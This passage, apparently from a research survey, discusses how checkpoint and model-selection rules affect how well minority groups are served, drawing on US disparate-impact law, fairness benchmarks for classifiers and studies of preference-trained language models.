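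In the choice between B and C, B's lead on the micro-average is far too small to be significant. A developer who keeps the top scorer unless another model is significantly better will release B, while one who protects the minority unless that significantly lowers the average will release C. The two developers have the same evidence and disagree only about which mistake would be worse.

Richard Jeffrey argued against Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. A developer could similarly publish how well each candidate model fits each group, with the uncertainty. That would help outsiders judge the choice, but a developer who releases a single model still has to decide which errors to risk.

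### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

US discrimination law can require an organization to choose the less discriminatory of two equally effective practices. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The defendant can reply that the practice serves a legitimate need, but this defense fails if a *less discriminatory alternative* would serve that need as well. Official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applied this test to lenders, requiring a need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". Black and colleagues conclude that a lender takes a legal risk if it doesn't adopt the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models.

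That risk has fallen since they wrote. An April 2025 executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the credit act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect in July 2026, but it is unclear whether courts will agree with it, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a challenge by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association in October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this challenge as the second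 suit against the rule.

Other agencies have moved the same way. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed similar changes to its rules in January and August.

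The disparate-impact doctrine survives in Supreme Court rulings, which agencies can't repeal. The CFPB rule acknowledges that the court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the main employment and housing laws. The court has never decided whether the credit act allows them.

HUD argues that the threat of liability pushes organisations to consider race in order to balance their outcomes, which the Constitution permits only in narrow circumstances. Kim's argument is a partial reply, because a lender that picks among equally accurate models still applies the same model to everybody. But the lender would be choosing that model for its racial effects, which is what HUD objects to.

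These laws cover areas such as loans, jobs and housing. They don't require an AI assistant to match every group's preferences equally well, so for assistants the doctrine is at most an analogy.

### Ties that disappear on new data

Two models that tie on one validation set may not be equally good. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B on Anthropic's comparisons, one with DPO and one as a separate reward model. On held-out data from the same source, both ranked 70.8% of comparisons correctly. On five other datasets, the DPO model averaged 59.7% and the reward model 64.1%.

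The result also varied with the new data. The reward model led by about five points on Nectar, a collection of chat responses, while the two still tied on answers to questions from an online forum. On summaries, the DPO model led by about one point. With the larger Gemma-7B, the DPO model was 3.6 points ahead on the original source but two points behind on the others.

These results weaken the claim that a developer can choose among near-equal models without losing accuracy, since a model chosen for its fit to a minority may turn out worse for everyone on new prompts. Choosing the model with the highest average carries the same risk. A developer can reduce this risk by first testing the near-equal models on comparisons from another source.

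### Searching for a good minority score

A developer who searches many near-equal models for the one that best fits a minority will tend to find one that scored well on the validation data by chance. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

In one study, researchers trained four types of classifier on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. They repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1%, about twice that of any other type. On its best division, however, its gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. Someone who reported only that division could present the method with the largest average gap as the fairest.

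The gaps also changed when the population did. In a second experiment, the classifiers learned from data on one part of Boston and made predictions for another. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7% to 30.6%, although its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 91.8%. The gap grew for all four types of classifier, both in this experiment and on a dataset about income.

The size of the problem in preference training depends on the number of candidates and the size of the group. Suppose 12 checkpoints all have a true fit of 66% to a minority with 200 validation comparisons, and any two checkpoints rank a fifth of those comparisons differently. The best measured fit will exceed the true fit by about 3.6 points on average. With 100 checkpoints, the excess will be about 5.6 points. For a majority with 1,800 comparisons, both figures would be a third as large.

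Searching can still help the minority if the candidates really differ. If their true fits have a standard deviation of three points, the best-scoring of 12 candidates will appear about 6.1 points better than average and actually be about 3.9 points better. If the standard deviation is only one point, the apparent gain is about 4.0 points and the real one about 0.7. A developer can find out which case applies by scoring the chosen model on minority comparisons not used in the search.

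*D-Hacking* proposes that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis, so that claims about fairness face the same scrutiny as claims about accuracy. It doesn't recommend giving up the search.

### Combining near-equal models

A developer doesn't have to reduce the tied candidates to one. Black and colleagues describe three ways of using a set of acceptable models:

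- Let the models vote on each case.
- Draw a model at random for each case.
- Draw one model at random and use it for everybody.

Black and colleagues suggest having the models vote when consistency matters, as in government decisions, and picking a model at random each time for frequent, low-stakes choices such as which advertisement to show. Picking one model at random and keeping it suits lenders or employers, provided each firm makes its own draw, so that the same people aren't refused everywhere. Black and colleagues distinguish all three methods from an arbitrary choice because someone has considered the options and decided to leave the outcome to a vote or to chance.

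None of the three methods guarantees that a minority's preferences will be served. Suppose that seven of 12 near-equal models favour response A on a contested question and five favour B. Voting always produces A, while drawing a model at random for each user produces B about 42% of the time. But that figure depends on accidents of training, not on how many people prefer B. If all 12 models have learned the majority's answer, B never appears. Serving the minority requires models whose differences reflect disagreements among people.

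### Separate models for each group

The simplest approach is to give each group its own model. In the four-checkpoint example, a developer could serve the majority with B and the minority with D. Each group then gets its best available fit (76% for the majority and 69% for the minority), and the micro-average is 75.3%, higher than for any single checkpoint. Brodkey and colleagues' coffee study also found that serving groups differently helped the worst-served group.

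Here the developer only needs to keep two checkpoints from the same run. Training a separate model on each group's comparisons would also remove the direct conflict between groups, but each model would learn from less data. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, training on a group's own 2,000 comparisons instead of a pool of 20,000 lowers the ceiling on improvement by about 12%, other things being equal. That loss may be worth accepting if much of the pooled data pulls the model away from what the group wants.

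The system also needs to identify which group each user belongs to. If it infers this, some people will get the wrong model. Serving B and D is still better for both groups than giving everyone C, as long as the system misclassifies fewer than 20% of each group. But if the minority makes up 10% of users and the system classifies 90% of each group correctly, half of the people it treats as minority members belong to the majority.

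People also belong to many groups at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being a parent or living in a city, define 1,024 combinations, and most would have too few comparisons to train or test a model.

### Mixing models

Interpolation can cover many combinations with a few models. By the formula behind DPO, the ideal model for a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Let π₁ be the ideal model for one group's reward r₁, and π₂ the ideal model for another's reward r₂. Multiplying π₁ to the power λ by π₂ to the power 1 − λ gives a model proportional to

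π₀ · exp([λ · r₁ + (1 − λ) · r₂]/β)

Averaging the log-odds of two groups' models, with a weight of λ on the first, gives the ideal model for a reward that gives the first group a weight of λ. A developer can therefore train one model for each group and let each user set λ afterwards. If both models favour the same response, every mixture does too. If the log-odds of response A over response B are +1 under the first model and −3 under the second, the mixture favours A only when λ is above 75%.

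The formula applies to whole responses, and running two large models for every user is expensive. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues therefore averaged the models' parameters in *Rewarded Soups* (2023). They fine-tuned copies of the same starting model on different rewards and found that the averaged models gave trade-offs close to those from training directly on each mixture of rewards. However, an averaged model may not keep the answers on which the original models agree.

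Interpolation also assumes that preferences are additive. Someone who belongs to two groups may want something that neither group's model provides, and no value of λ will produce it.

### Models that adapt to the user

A third approach uses one model that takes information about the user as an input. Ramesh and colleagues did this in a basic way by naming a country in the prompt. Sriyash Poddar and colleagues (2024) trained a system that summarises a user's preferences from a few of that person's comparisons and uses the summary to predict rewards. The system needs no group labels, and it predicted conflicting preferences better than one pooled reward model.

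A few comparisons can be enough to tell which group a user belongs to, if they concern questions on which the groups disagree. Suppose that a minority makes up 10% of users, that the two groups want opposite answers to these questions, and that each person gives their own group's answer 80% of the time. The odds that a new user belongs to the minority start at 1 to 9. Each answer typical of the minority multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each answer typical of the majority divides them by 4. After five questions, a minority member will typically have given four minority answers and one majority answer, which brings the odds to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%.

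The same calculation shows why privacy is a concern. If the questions divide people by religion or politics, the system can infer which group a user belongs to from five answers. Letting users pick a model avoids the inference, but they then have to know which model suits them.

Keeping several models also makes safety testing harder. Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning can cause harm that the score on the trained task doesn't reveal, so every version needs its own tests. A developer can test two checkpoints, but not every possible mixture or every user summary. Some outputs, such as public notices and shared documents, can't be tailored to one group because both groups read them.

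All of these systems need a default for people they know nothing about. A system that starts from the most likely group will treat every new user as a member of the majority, so minority members get a worse fit until they have given enough answers. If people choose for themselves, many may never change the setting. Suppose that 80% of each group keep the default and the rest pick the checkpoint that suits them best. With B as the default, the minority's average fit is 60.2%, only 2.2 points higher than if B were the only model. Making C the default raises the minority's average to 66.6% and lowers the majority's from 76% to 75.2%. The choice of default therefore affects the minority more than the option to switch does, and the developer still needs a rule for choosing that default.

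## Evidence from image, text and medical classifiers

The arguments for averages, for maximin and for a stated choice among near-equal models all depend on the assumption that the selection rule affects how well the chosen model serves different groups. To test this cleanly, researchers train one set of candidates, apply two rules to it and compare how the selected models perform for each group on new data. Some studies do this. Others show only that candidates differ in how well they serve each group, so a rule could matter, but not that any practical rule does.

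Most of the controlled evidence comes from classifiers, models that sort images, texts or medical records into categories. Classification tasks have right answers, so these studies can't show what happens when two groups want opposite things. Many also define groups, such as "men with blond hair", partly by the right answer, whereas group fit covers all the comparisons that a group of people made.

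### The same runs, stopped at different points

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, online comments, sentence pairs, chest X-rays and clinical notes, training over 10,000 models. To study stopping, they computed several validation scores throughout each run on six of the datasets. For each score, they measured worst-group accuracy on test data at the point where the score was best, and compared it with the highest worst-group accuracy at any stopping point. Every score was applied to the same runs, so the experiment isolates the effect of the stopping rule.

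The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy two of the criteria lost. Worst-class accuracy is the model's accuracy on the category it gets right least often, such as "toxic". A developer can compute it without knowing which group anyone belongs to.

| Dataset | Task | Smallest group's share of training data | Loss, stopping at best overall accuracy | Loss, stopping at best worst-class accuracy |
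|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Any disease in a chest X-ray | 0.3% | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes | Death, from clinical notes | 4.2% | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | Blond hair in a photograph | 0.9% | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | 0.7% | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Any disease in a chest X-ray | 2.6% | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs in photographs | 8.6% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
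| Average | | | 15.0 | 1.8 |

The losses varied a lot between models. The 30.9 figure for CheXpert has a spread of 24.9, so some models lost little and others far more. On MetaShift, where even the smallest group is fairly large, the two criteria gave nearly the same results.

The stopping criterion mattered at least as much as the training method. When the algorithms had no group labels, average worst-group accuracy on these six datasets was 65.6% with ordinary training and 74.5% with the best alternative. Changing the method therefore made a difference of about nine points, compared with about 13 for changing the stopping criterion.

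Yang and colleagues picked each stopping point after the run, using scores from throughout it, so early stopping may not bring the same benefit. Apicella and colleagues found that the target metric was usually the best criterion for choosing among saved checkpoints but an unreliable one for deciding when to end a run.

### More alarms, more of them false

An example shows why the two criteria lead to different choices. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Checkpoint P flags 60 of the ill patients and 40 of the healthy ones, while checkpoint Q flags 85 of the ill and 170 of the healthy.

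| Checkpoint | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for ill patients | Accuracy for healthy patients | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92.0% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 60.0% |
| Q | 81.5% | 85.0% | 81.1% | 33.3% |

P has higher overall accuracy because healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one. Q's worst-class accuracy is 81.1%, compared with 60.0% for P, but two thirds of Q's alarms are false.

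The last column shows the model's precision. Across their real models, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision (the lowest precision for any category). They warn against judging models by worst-group accuracy alone, especially in medical diagnosis.

Part of the gain from worst-class stopping may therefore come from choosing a model that flags cases more readily, rather than one that has learned more about the neglected group. A developer could get some of the same effect from a single checkpoint by lowering its threshold for flagging a case. Preference training has no direct counterpart to this, because the order of the two responses in a comparison is arbitrary. There is therefore no rare class to protect, and worst-class accuracy can't stand in for group labels.

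### Choosing the settings as well as the stopping point

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested the rule on a wider set of candidates. They applied seven training methods to four datasets: CelebA, CivilComments, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each one five times. They then chose the settings and epoch together, using either worst-group or average validation accuracy.

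The table gives test accuracy for the worst-served group, averaged over the four datasets. "Reweighting" means sampling every class or group equally often, and "subsampling" means discarding examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first model got wrong.

| Training method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
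|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Reweighting classes | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Subsampling classes | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

The seven methods lost 16.5 points on average, more than any training method gained over ordinary training. Yang and colleagues summarise this result as a drop of over 20%, but only one method lost that much. Ordinary training with the worst-group rule (73.5%) beat every method with the average rule, including group DRO.

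Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it. But *Change is Hard* found that selecting by worst-class instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered performance by less than two points on average. A developer without group labels can therefore use worst-class accuracy rather than overall accuracy, at least when the groups depend partly on class.

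The number and variety of candidate models probably matter too. Sagawa and colleagues tuned ordinary training by worst-group accuracy and reached 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues used the same rule and reached 79.7% and 85.5%. Their broader search, which covered learning rates and batch sizes, is a likely reason for the difference, although the studies also differ in other ways.

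Early checkpoints were often useful candidates. For reweighting and group DRO, worst-group accuracy sometimes peaked early and then declined. Restricting the candidates to models trained to the end with a weak penalty on large parameters lowered worst-group accuracy by 6.5 to 12 points for six of the methods, even though selection was still based on worst-group accuracy. With group subsampling, it fell by only 1.5 points. Subsampling discards most of the majority's data but makes the stopping point much less important.

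### Medical images and groups of patients

*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness in medical imaging, avoids two of the difficulties above. It groups patients by age, sex, race or skin type, regardless of diagnosis. Its main measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC doesn't depend on the score at which the model flags a patient as ill.

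The researchers trained ordinary models with many settings on ten collections of images, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. They then compared three selection rules:

- *Overall performance* keeps the model with the best score on all patients together.
- *Minimax Pareto selection* first discards any model that another model beats for one group without doing worse for the rest. From those left, it keeps the one with the highest worst-group AUC.
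- *Distance to optimal* imagines a model that gives each group the best AUC that any candidate gives it, and keeps the real model closest to that ideal.

Applied to the group fits in the four-checkpoint example, these rules would keep B, D and C respectively.

For each dataset and patient characteristic, the researchers ranked the rules from 1 (best) to 3. On worst-group AUC, minimax Pareto selection had an average rank of about 1.5, significantly better than the roughly 2.5 for selection by overall performance. On overall AUC, minimax Pareto selection was not significantly worse. The study thus isolates the effect of the selection rule and finds that minimax Pareto selection helps the worst-served patients without clearly reducing performance for patients as a whole.

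However, ranks don't show how large the benefit was. A rule that wins by a tenth of a point everywhere gets the same rank as one that wins by ten points. The lack of a significant overall loss also doesn't prove there was none, since the test had only ten collections, some with a few hundred scans or fewer.

The benchmark also compared ordinary training with ten other methods, most designed to reduce bias, using minimax Pareto selection for all of them. None was significantly better than ordinary training on worst-group AUC, overall AUC or the gap between groups. SWAD, which averages the parameters from many points in a run instead of keeping one checkpoint, performed most consistently, but its lead was not significant.

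### Stopping conditions in graph networks

*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) combined three stopping conditions with eight training methods and four network designs on nine graphs. The networks made predictions about people from their attributes and their links to other people. In the largest graph, built from Wikidata, the task was to predict whether someone is a politician, and the groups were men and women.

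Training stopped at the best value of accuracy, of F1 (a score that balances precision against the share of positive cases found) or of a mixed score:

accuracy + F1 − 0.5 × (parity gap + opportunity gap)

The parity gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts "yes". The opportunity gap is the same difference among people for whom "yes" is correct.

Sasaki then estimated how much of the variation in each outcome came from each of the three choices. The table gives the shares for the two gaps.

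| Type of graph | Outcome | Training method | Network design | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Parity gap | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| Synthetic | Opportunity gap | 12.3% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| Social network | Parity gap | 84.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Social network | Opportunity gap | 69.1% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| Knowledge graph | Parity gap | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.4% |
| Knowledge graph | Opportunity gap | 48.3% | 2.3% | 49.5% |

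The stopping condition mattered more than the network design in all six rows, and more than the training method in two of them. Sasaki calls stopping conditions the most important factor for fairness in synthetic and knowledge graphs. That claim is too strong for the parity gap, where the training method mattered more.

These figures support the claim that the stopping rule affects groups, but one of the three stopping conditions includes the gaps that the study measures. The result may therefore be stronger evidence about adding fairness to the criterion than about choosing between two ordinary scores. A smaller gap also needn't mean that anyone is better served. The parity gap doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct, and in the three knowledge graphs, more accurate models tended to have larger gaps, so a stopping condition could narrow the gap by keeping a less accurate model.

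### Candidates that differ by chance

Three other studies show how much candidates can differ in their treatment of groups without comparing selection rules.

Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, trained 50 versions of CheXNet, a network that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays. The versions had the same settings and the same pretrained starting parameters, and differed only in the order in which they saw the images. For each sign of disease, such as a mass, the models' overall AUC varied by no more than 0.023. But the gap between a model's detection rates for men and women who had the sign varied by up to 22.6 percentage points.

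The contrast is striking, but the two measures are not quite comparable, because detection rates depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, which each model set separately, and AUC does not. Some signs also had little more than 50 test cases per sex, so a few patients could change a rate by several percentage points. The figure of 0.226 is the difference between the two most extreme of 50 models, for the sign where that difference was largest. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, this range implies a standard deviation of about five percentage points. That would still be a large difference between models that a developer might consider interchangeable.

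Even fixing the data order does not remove the variation. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues repeated training runs 16 times with the same data, settings and random seed. Parallel processing and rounding still made the models differ. In the most extreme case, a parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. In another, two runs scored 17.9% and 20.4% on a measure of disparate impact, on either side of a 20% threshold that has featured in a US legal case. Of the 32 conference papers on fairness in deep learning that they reviewed, only 11 had used more than one run in their evaluation.

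Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated where such variation comes from. They trained small networks on US census data to predict people's income or employment, and on CelebA to recognise smiles. Their main fairness score averaged the differences between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate.

Researchers repeated training 50 times with the same data order but different starting parameters, and another 50 times with the same starting parameters but different data orders. On the income task, the fairness scores of runs with the same data order rose and fell together over the epochs, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 for runs that shared only their starting parameters. Data order therefore caused most of the variation in fairness scores.

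Fairness also changed substantially between consecutive epochs, long after overall performance had settled. The fairness scores from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run had almost the same distribution as the final scores of 200 separate runs. A developer who saves checkpoints from one run may therefore have as wide a choice of fairness scores as one who trains the model many times.

Predictions for small groups changed most because they were less certain. When a group has fewer training examples, more of its predictions fall close to the boundary between two answers, where a small update can flip them. The smallest group in the income data was women with high incomes. Between epochs 100 and 300, the share of these women whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group. Because they are a small part of the data, those changes barely affect the overall score.

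The last training updates had the strongest influence on fairness. Researchers took trained networks and trained them for one more epoch, ordering the data so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This improved the fairness score about as much as established bias-reduction methods did. Ending with three low earners for every high earner made fairness worse than before. Both orders used the whole dataset and had little effect on overall performance.

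Ganesh and colleagues measured the fairness of their checkpoints on test data, so a developer may not be able to identify the best-scoring checkpoint in advance. But the differences between checkpoints were more than measurement noise. The researchers picked sequences of training batches that had led to good or bad fairness on validation data, then trained other networks on the same sequences. The fairness of those networks on test data shifted in the same direction. This suggests that a rule could exploit the variation, though the researchers didn't test one.

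### When the validation set is small

In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) isolated the effect of the selection criterion in a simulation where they knew the ground truth. They used several methods for serving many groups with one model. Three of these methods repeatedly find a group for which the model predicts badly and correct its predictions for that group. They designed the data so that different settings minimized total loss and worst-group loss, then tuned each method by one of these losses or the other, over 20 runs.

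With 26,000 training points per run, tuning by worst-group loss helped the worst-served group, and tuning by total loss gave a lower total loss. With 260 points, tuning by worst-group loss became unreliable. For a randomised method called Sleeping Expert, it produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss did. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to tune for the score they care about if they have enough validation data, and otherwise to consider total loss, which is less noisy.

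This simulation is direct evidence for the objection that maximin can fail the people it is meant to protect when there is little data about them. But it is artificial, and it doesn't show how much data is enough in other settings.

One possible response is to build the noise into the stopping rule. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes a method that trains in successive rounds and estimates worst-group accuracy without true group labels, using groups that the model itself assigns. It stops adding rounds only when the estimate falls below its previous best by more than

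1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the best estimate so far and n is the number of validation examples in the worst group. On a dataset called UMNIST, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% even though its estimates tracked the true values less closely there.

The same margin would have helped in the four-checkpoint example, where stopping at the first fall in the worst-group score left the developer with A. With 200 minority comparisons, the margin is 6.8 points, so training would have continued past that two-point fall to D. But under this rule, training would also continue through real declines of up to nearly seven points.

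### When overall accuracy is a good guide

The strongest evidence that the rule may matter little comes from tabular data, such as census records and credit files. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt tested more than 340,000 configurations of 17 types of model on eight datasets in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*. They divided each dataset into four groups by two characteristics, usually race and sex. Overall and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87, so the configuration with the best overall accuracy usually had high worst-group accuracy too.

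They also compared choosing models by overall accuracy with choosing them by CVaR (conditional value at risk), which measures the average loss on the worst-predicted share of examples. For models built from many decision trees, both rules led to similar worst-group accuracy. For some neural networks trained to be robust, including ones trained with group DRO, choosing by CVaR led to significantly lower worst-group accuracy than choosing by overall accuracy, even though CVaR focuses on the worst-predicted examples.

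Even with a correlation of 0.87, a developer can choose among configurations that have the same overall accuracy but differ in worst-group accuracy. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy among these configurations would be about half of what it is across all configurations. The correlation also covers both good and bad configurations, while a developer usually chooses among the good ones, whose overall scores differ less. Gardner and colleagues did not report the results of selecting by worst-group accuracy.

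Part of the disagreement with *Change is Hard* comes from how groups are defined. Suppose the 1,000 patients in the earlier example are half men and half women, with equal rates of illness, and both checkpoints treat the sexes alike. If the groups are men and women, accuracy for each is 92.0% under P and 81.5% under Q, so the worst-group rule selects P, the model with the higher overall accuracy. If the groups are ill men, healthy men, ill women and healthy women, the rule selects Q, a very different model, even though neither sex was at a disadvantage under P.

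Groups in preference training are groups of people, as in the tabular study and *MEDFAIR*. The losses of 10 to 24 points in *Simple data balancing* and the average of 15 in *Change is Hard* are therefore poor estimates of what a minority of raters would lose under an average-based rule. *MEDFAIR* is better evidence that the rule can matter for groups of people, but its published ranks don't measure the size of the effect.

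## Evidence from preference-trained language models

A selection rule that helps a badly served group usually does so by correcting mistakes when the task has right answers, but it may only move errors from one group to another when people disagree. Researchers studying preference-trained language models have tracked the models' opinions through training, scored finished models against different groups, and counted what majority labels leave out. They have rarely compared selection rules, so most of this evidence is indirect.

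### Majority and minority margins during DPO

*No Preference Left Behind* includes training curves for popular and unpopular answers under DPO. Yao and colleagues built their comparisons from GlobalOpinionQA, which pairs multiple-choice survey questions about world affairs with each country's answers. GPT-3.5 rephrased every question in several styles and wrote a response expressing each possible answer. For each comparison, the researchers drew the preferred answer in proportion to its share in a country's survey and picked the rejected answer at random. They used 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa, and trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B.

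They then picked out the held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer was the most popular one, and those in which it was the least popular. In both models, DPO raised the margins for the most popular answers. The margins for the least popular answers stayed negative and kept falling, as expected when the majority supplies more of the conflicting comparisons.

Since those margins never rose above zero, an earlier checkpoint would not have ranked the minority's comparisons correctly either, but it would have given the minority's answers more often. Yao and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and the survey's, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The table gives that distance after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, after DPO, and after their own method, GDPO, which trains the model to choose opinions in the right proportions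 and then write a matching response.

| Country | Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States | Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan | Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa | Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

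The distance rose rapidly early in DPO, so a developer who ranked checkpoints by it would have chosen the pre-DPO model. A developer who tracked the majority's margins would have continued training.

However, the design makes this result almost unavoidable. Suppose the rejected answer is equally likely to be any of the others. Whenever two answers meet, each then wins in proportion to its survey share, which is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are the logarithms of the shares. By the formula for DPO's end point, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by share^(1/β). But fine-tuning has already taught the model the shares, so

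final probability is proportional to share^(1 + 1/β)

In one survey question about the European Union's response to climate change, the answers received 56%, 24%, 8%, 6% and 6% of the votes. DPO in effect counts every vote twice, so even with β = 1 it would raise the most popular answer to 81% and cut the 8% answer to 1.7%. With β = 0.1, the most popular answer would appear more than 99.9% of the time.

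The experiment therefore shows that DPO can crowd out minority answers, but not how quickly this happens in an ordinary assistant, whose fine-tuning data nobody has matched to a survey. The "minority" is the least popular answer to each question, not a group of people, so someone can be in the minority on one question and the majority on the next. Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison on human-written Amazon reviews of 692 films, and GDPO again came closest to the real spread of opinion.

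### Which stage of training sets a model's stances

If DPO only strengthens a leaning the model already has, an earlier choice may matter more. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through fine-tuning and then preference training. At each saved checkpoint, the model answered each of 550 questions five times. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and came from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated them. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two authors checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

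Fine-tuning changed stances quickly. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the run. When it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by one point and the supportive share by 15. The difference reflects the stances in the data, although developers use both datasets to teach general instruction-following. Of the relevant examples the researchers sampled, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

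Preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, usually moved stances less. The table shows the largest change in the share of any stance, in percentage points, for three algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard form of reinforcement learning, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 13 | 11 |
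| Immigration | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 10 | 27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems wrong for the 27-point shift on climate change. The timing of the changes matters more for checkpoint selection than their size. With one exception, every stance came close to its highest or lowest level within the first 42% of training, so a developer choosing among checkpoints from the second half of these runs would have had little influence on the model's stances.

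The changes were small partly because the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets mostly take the same position and differ in length or tone. To test this, the researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the labels favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's supportive answers by 53 points, SimPO raised them by 15, and PPO left them unchanged. When the labels favoured opposition, which the fine-tuned model rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Chen, Malladi and colleagues likewise found that DPO often leaves the reference model's rankings unchanged.

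The choice of a fine-tuning checkpoint, which usually becomes the reference model, may therefore have more effect on whose views an assistant expresses than the later choice of a DPO checkpoint. The study doesn't test this directly, because it measures average stances rather than how closely a model's answers match each group's views. The average stance on a topic can also stay constant while answers to individual questions move in opposite directions.

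### Losing the ability to follow another view

A model with a one-sided default could still serve people who disagree with it if it follows their view when they state it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this ability survives training. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one at each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end at a time, with 12 runs per model. At every checkpoint, they asked held-out questions neutrally and then with an instruction to answer from one end or the other.

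During fine-tuning, the models gave the trained answer to nearly all the neutral questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. Their ability to follow an instruction to lean the opposite way kept declining long afterwards. Dierking and colleagues also saw both effects with DPO and reinforcement learning, and on topics the training questions didn't cover.

These curves suggest a case for stopping early. Suppose a developer ranks checkpoints by how often they give the trained answer to neutral questions. That score soon approaches 100% and stays there, yet the later checkpoints serve dissenting users worse. Choosing the earliest of these nearly tied checkpoints would leave the majority almost as well served. In the small model of training with unrelated preferences, by contrast, the minority kept gaining while the average was flat, and stopping early harmed it. A developer therefore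 can't tell from a flat validation score alone whether further training is helping or harming the minority.

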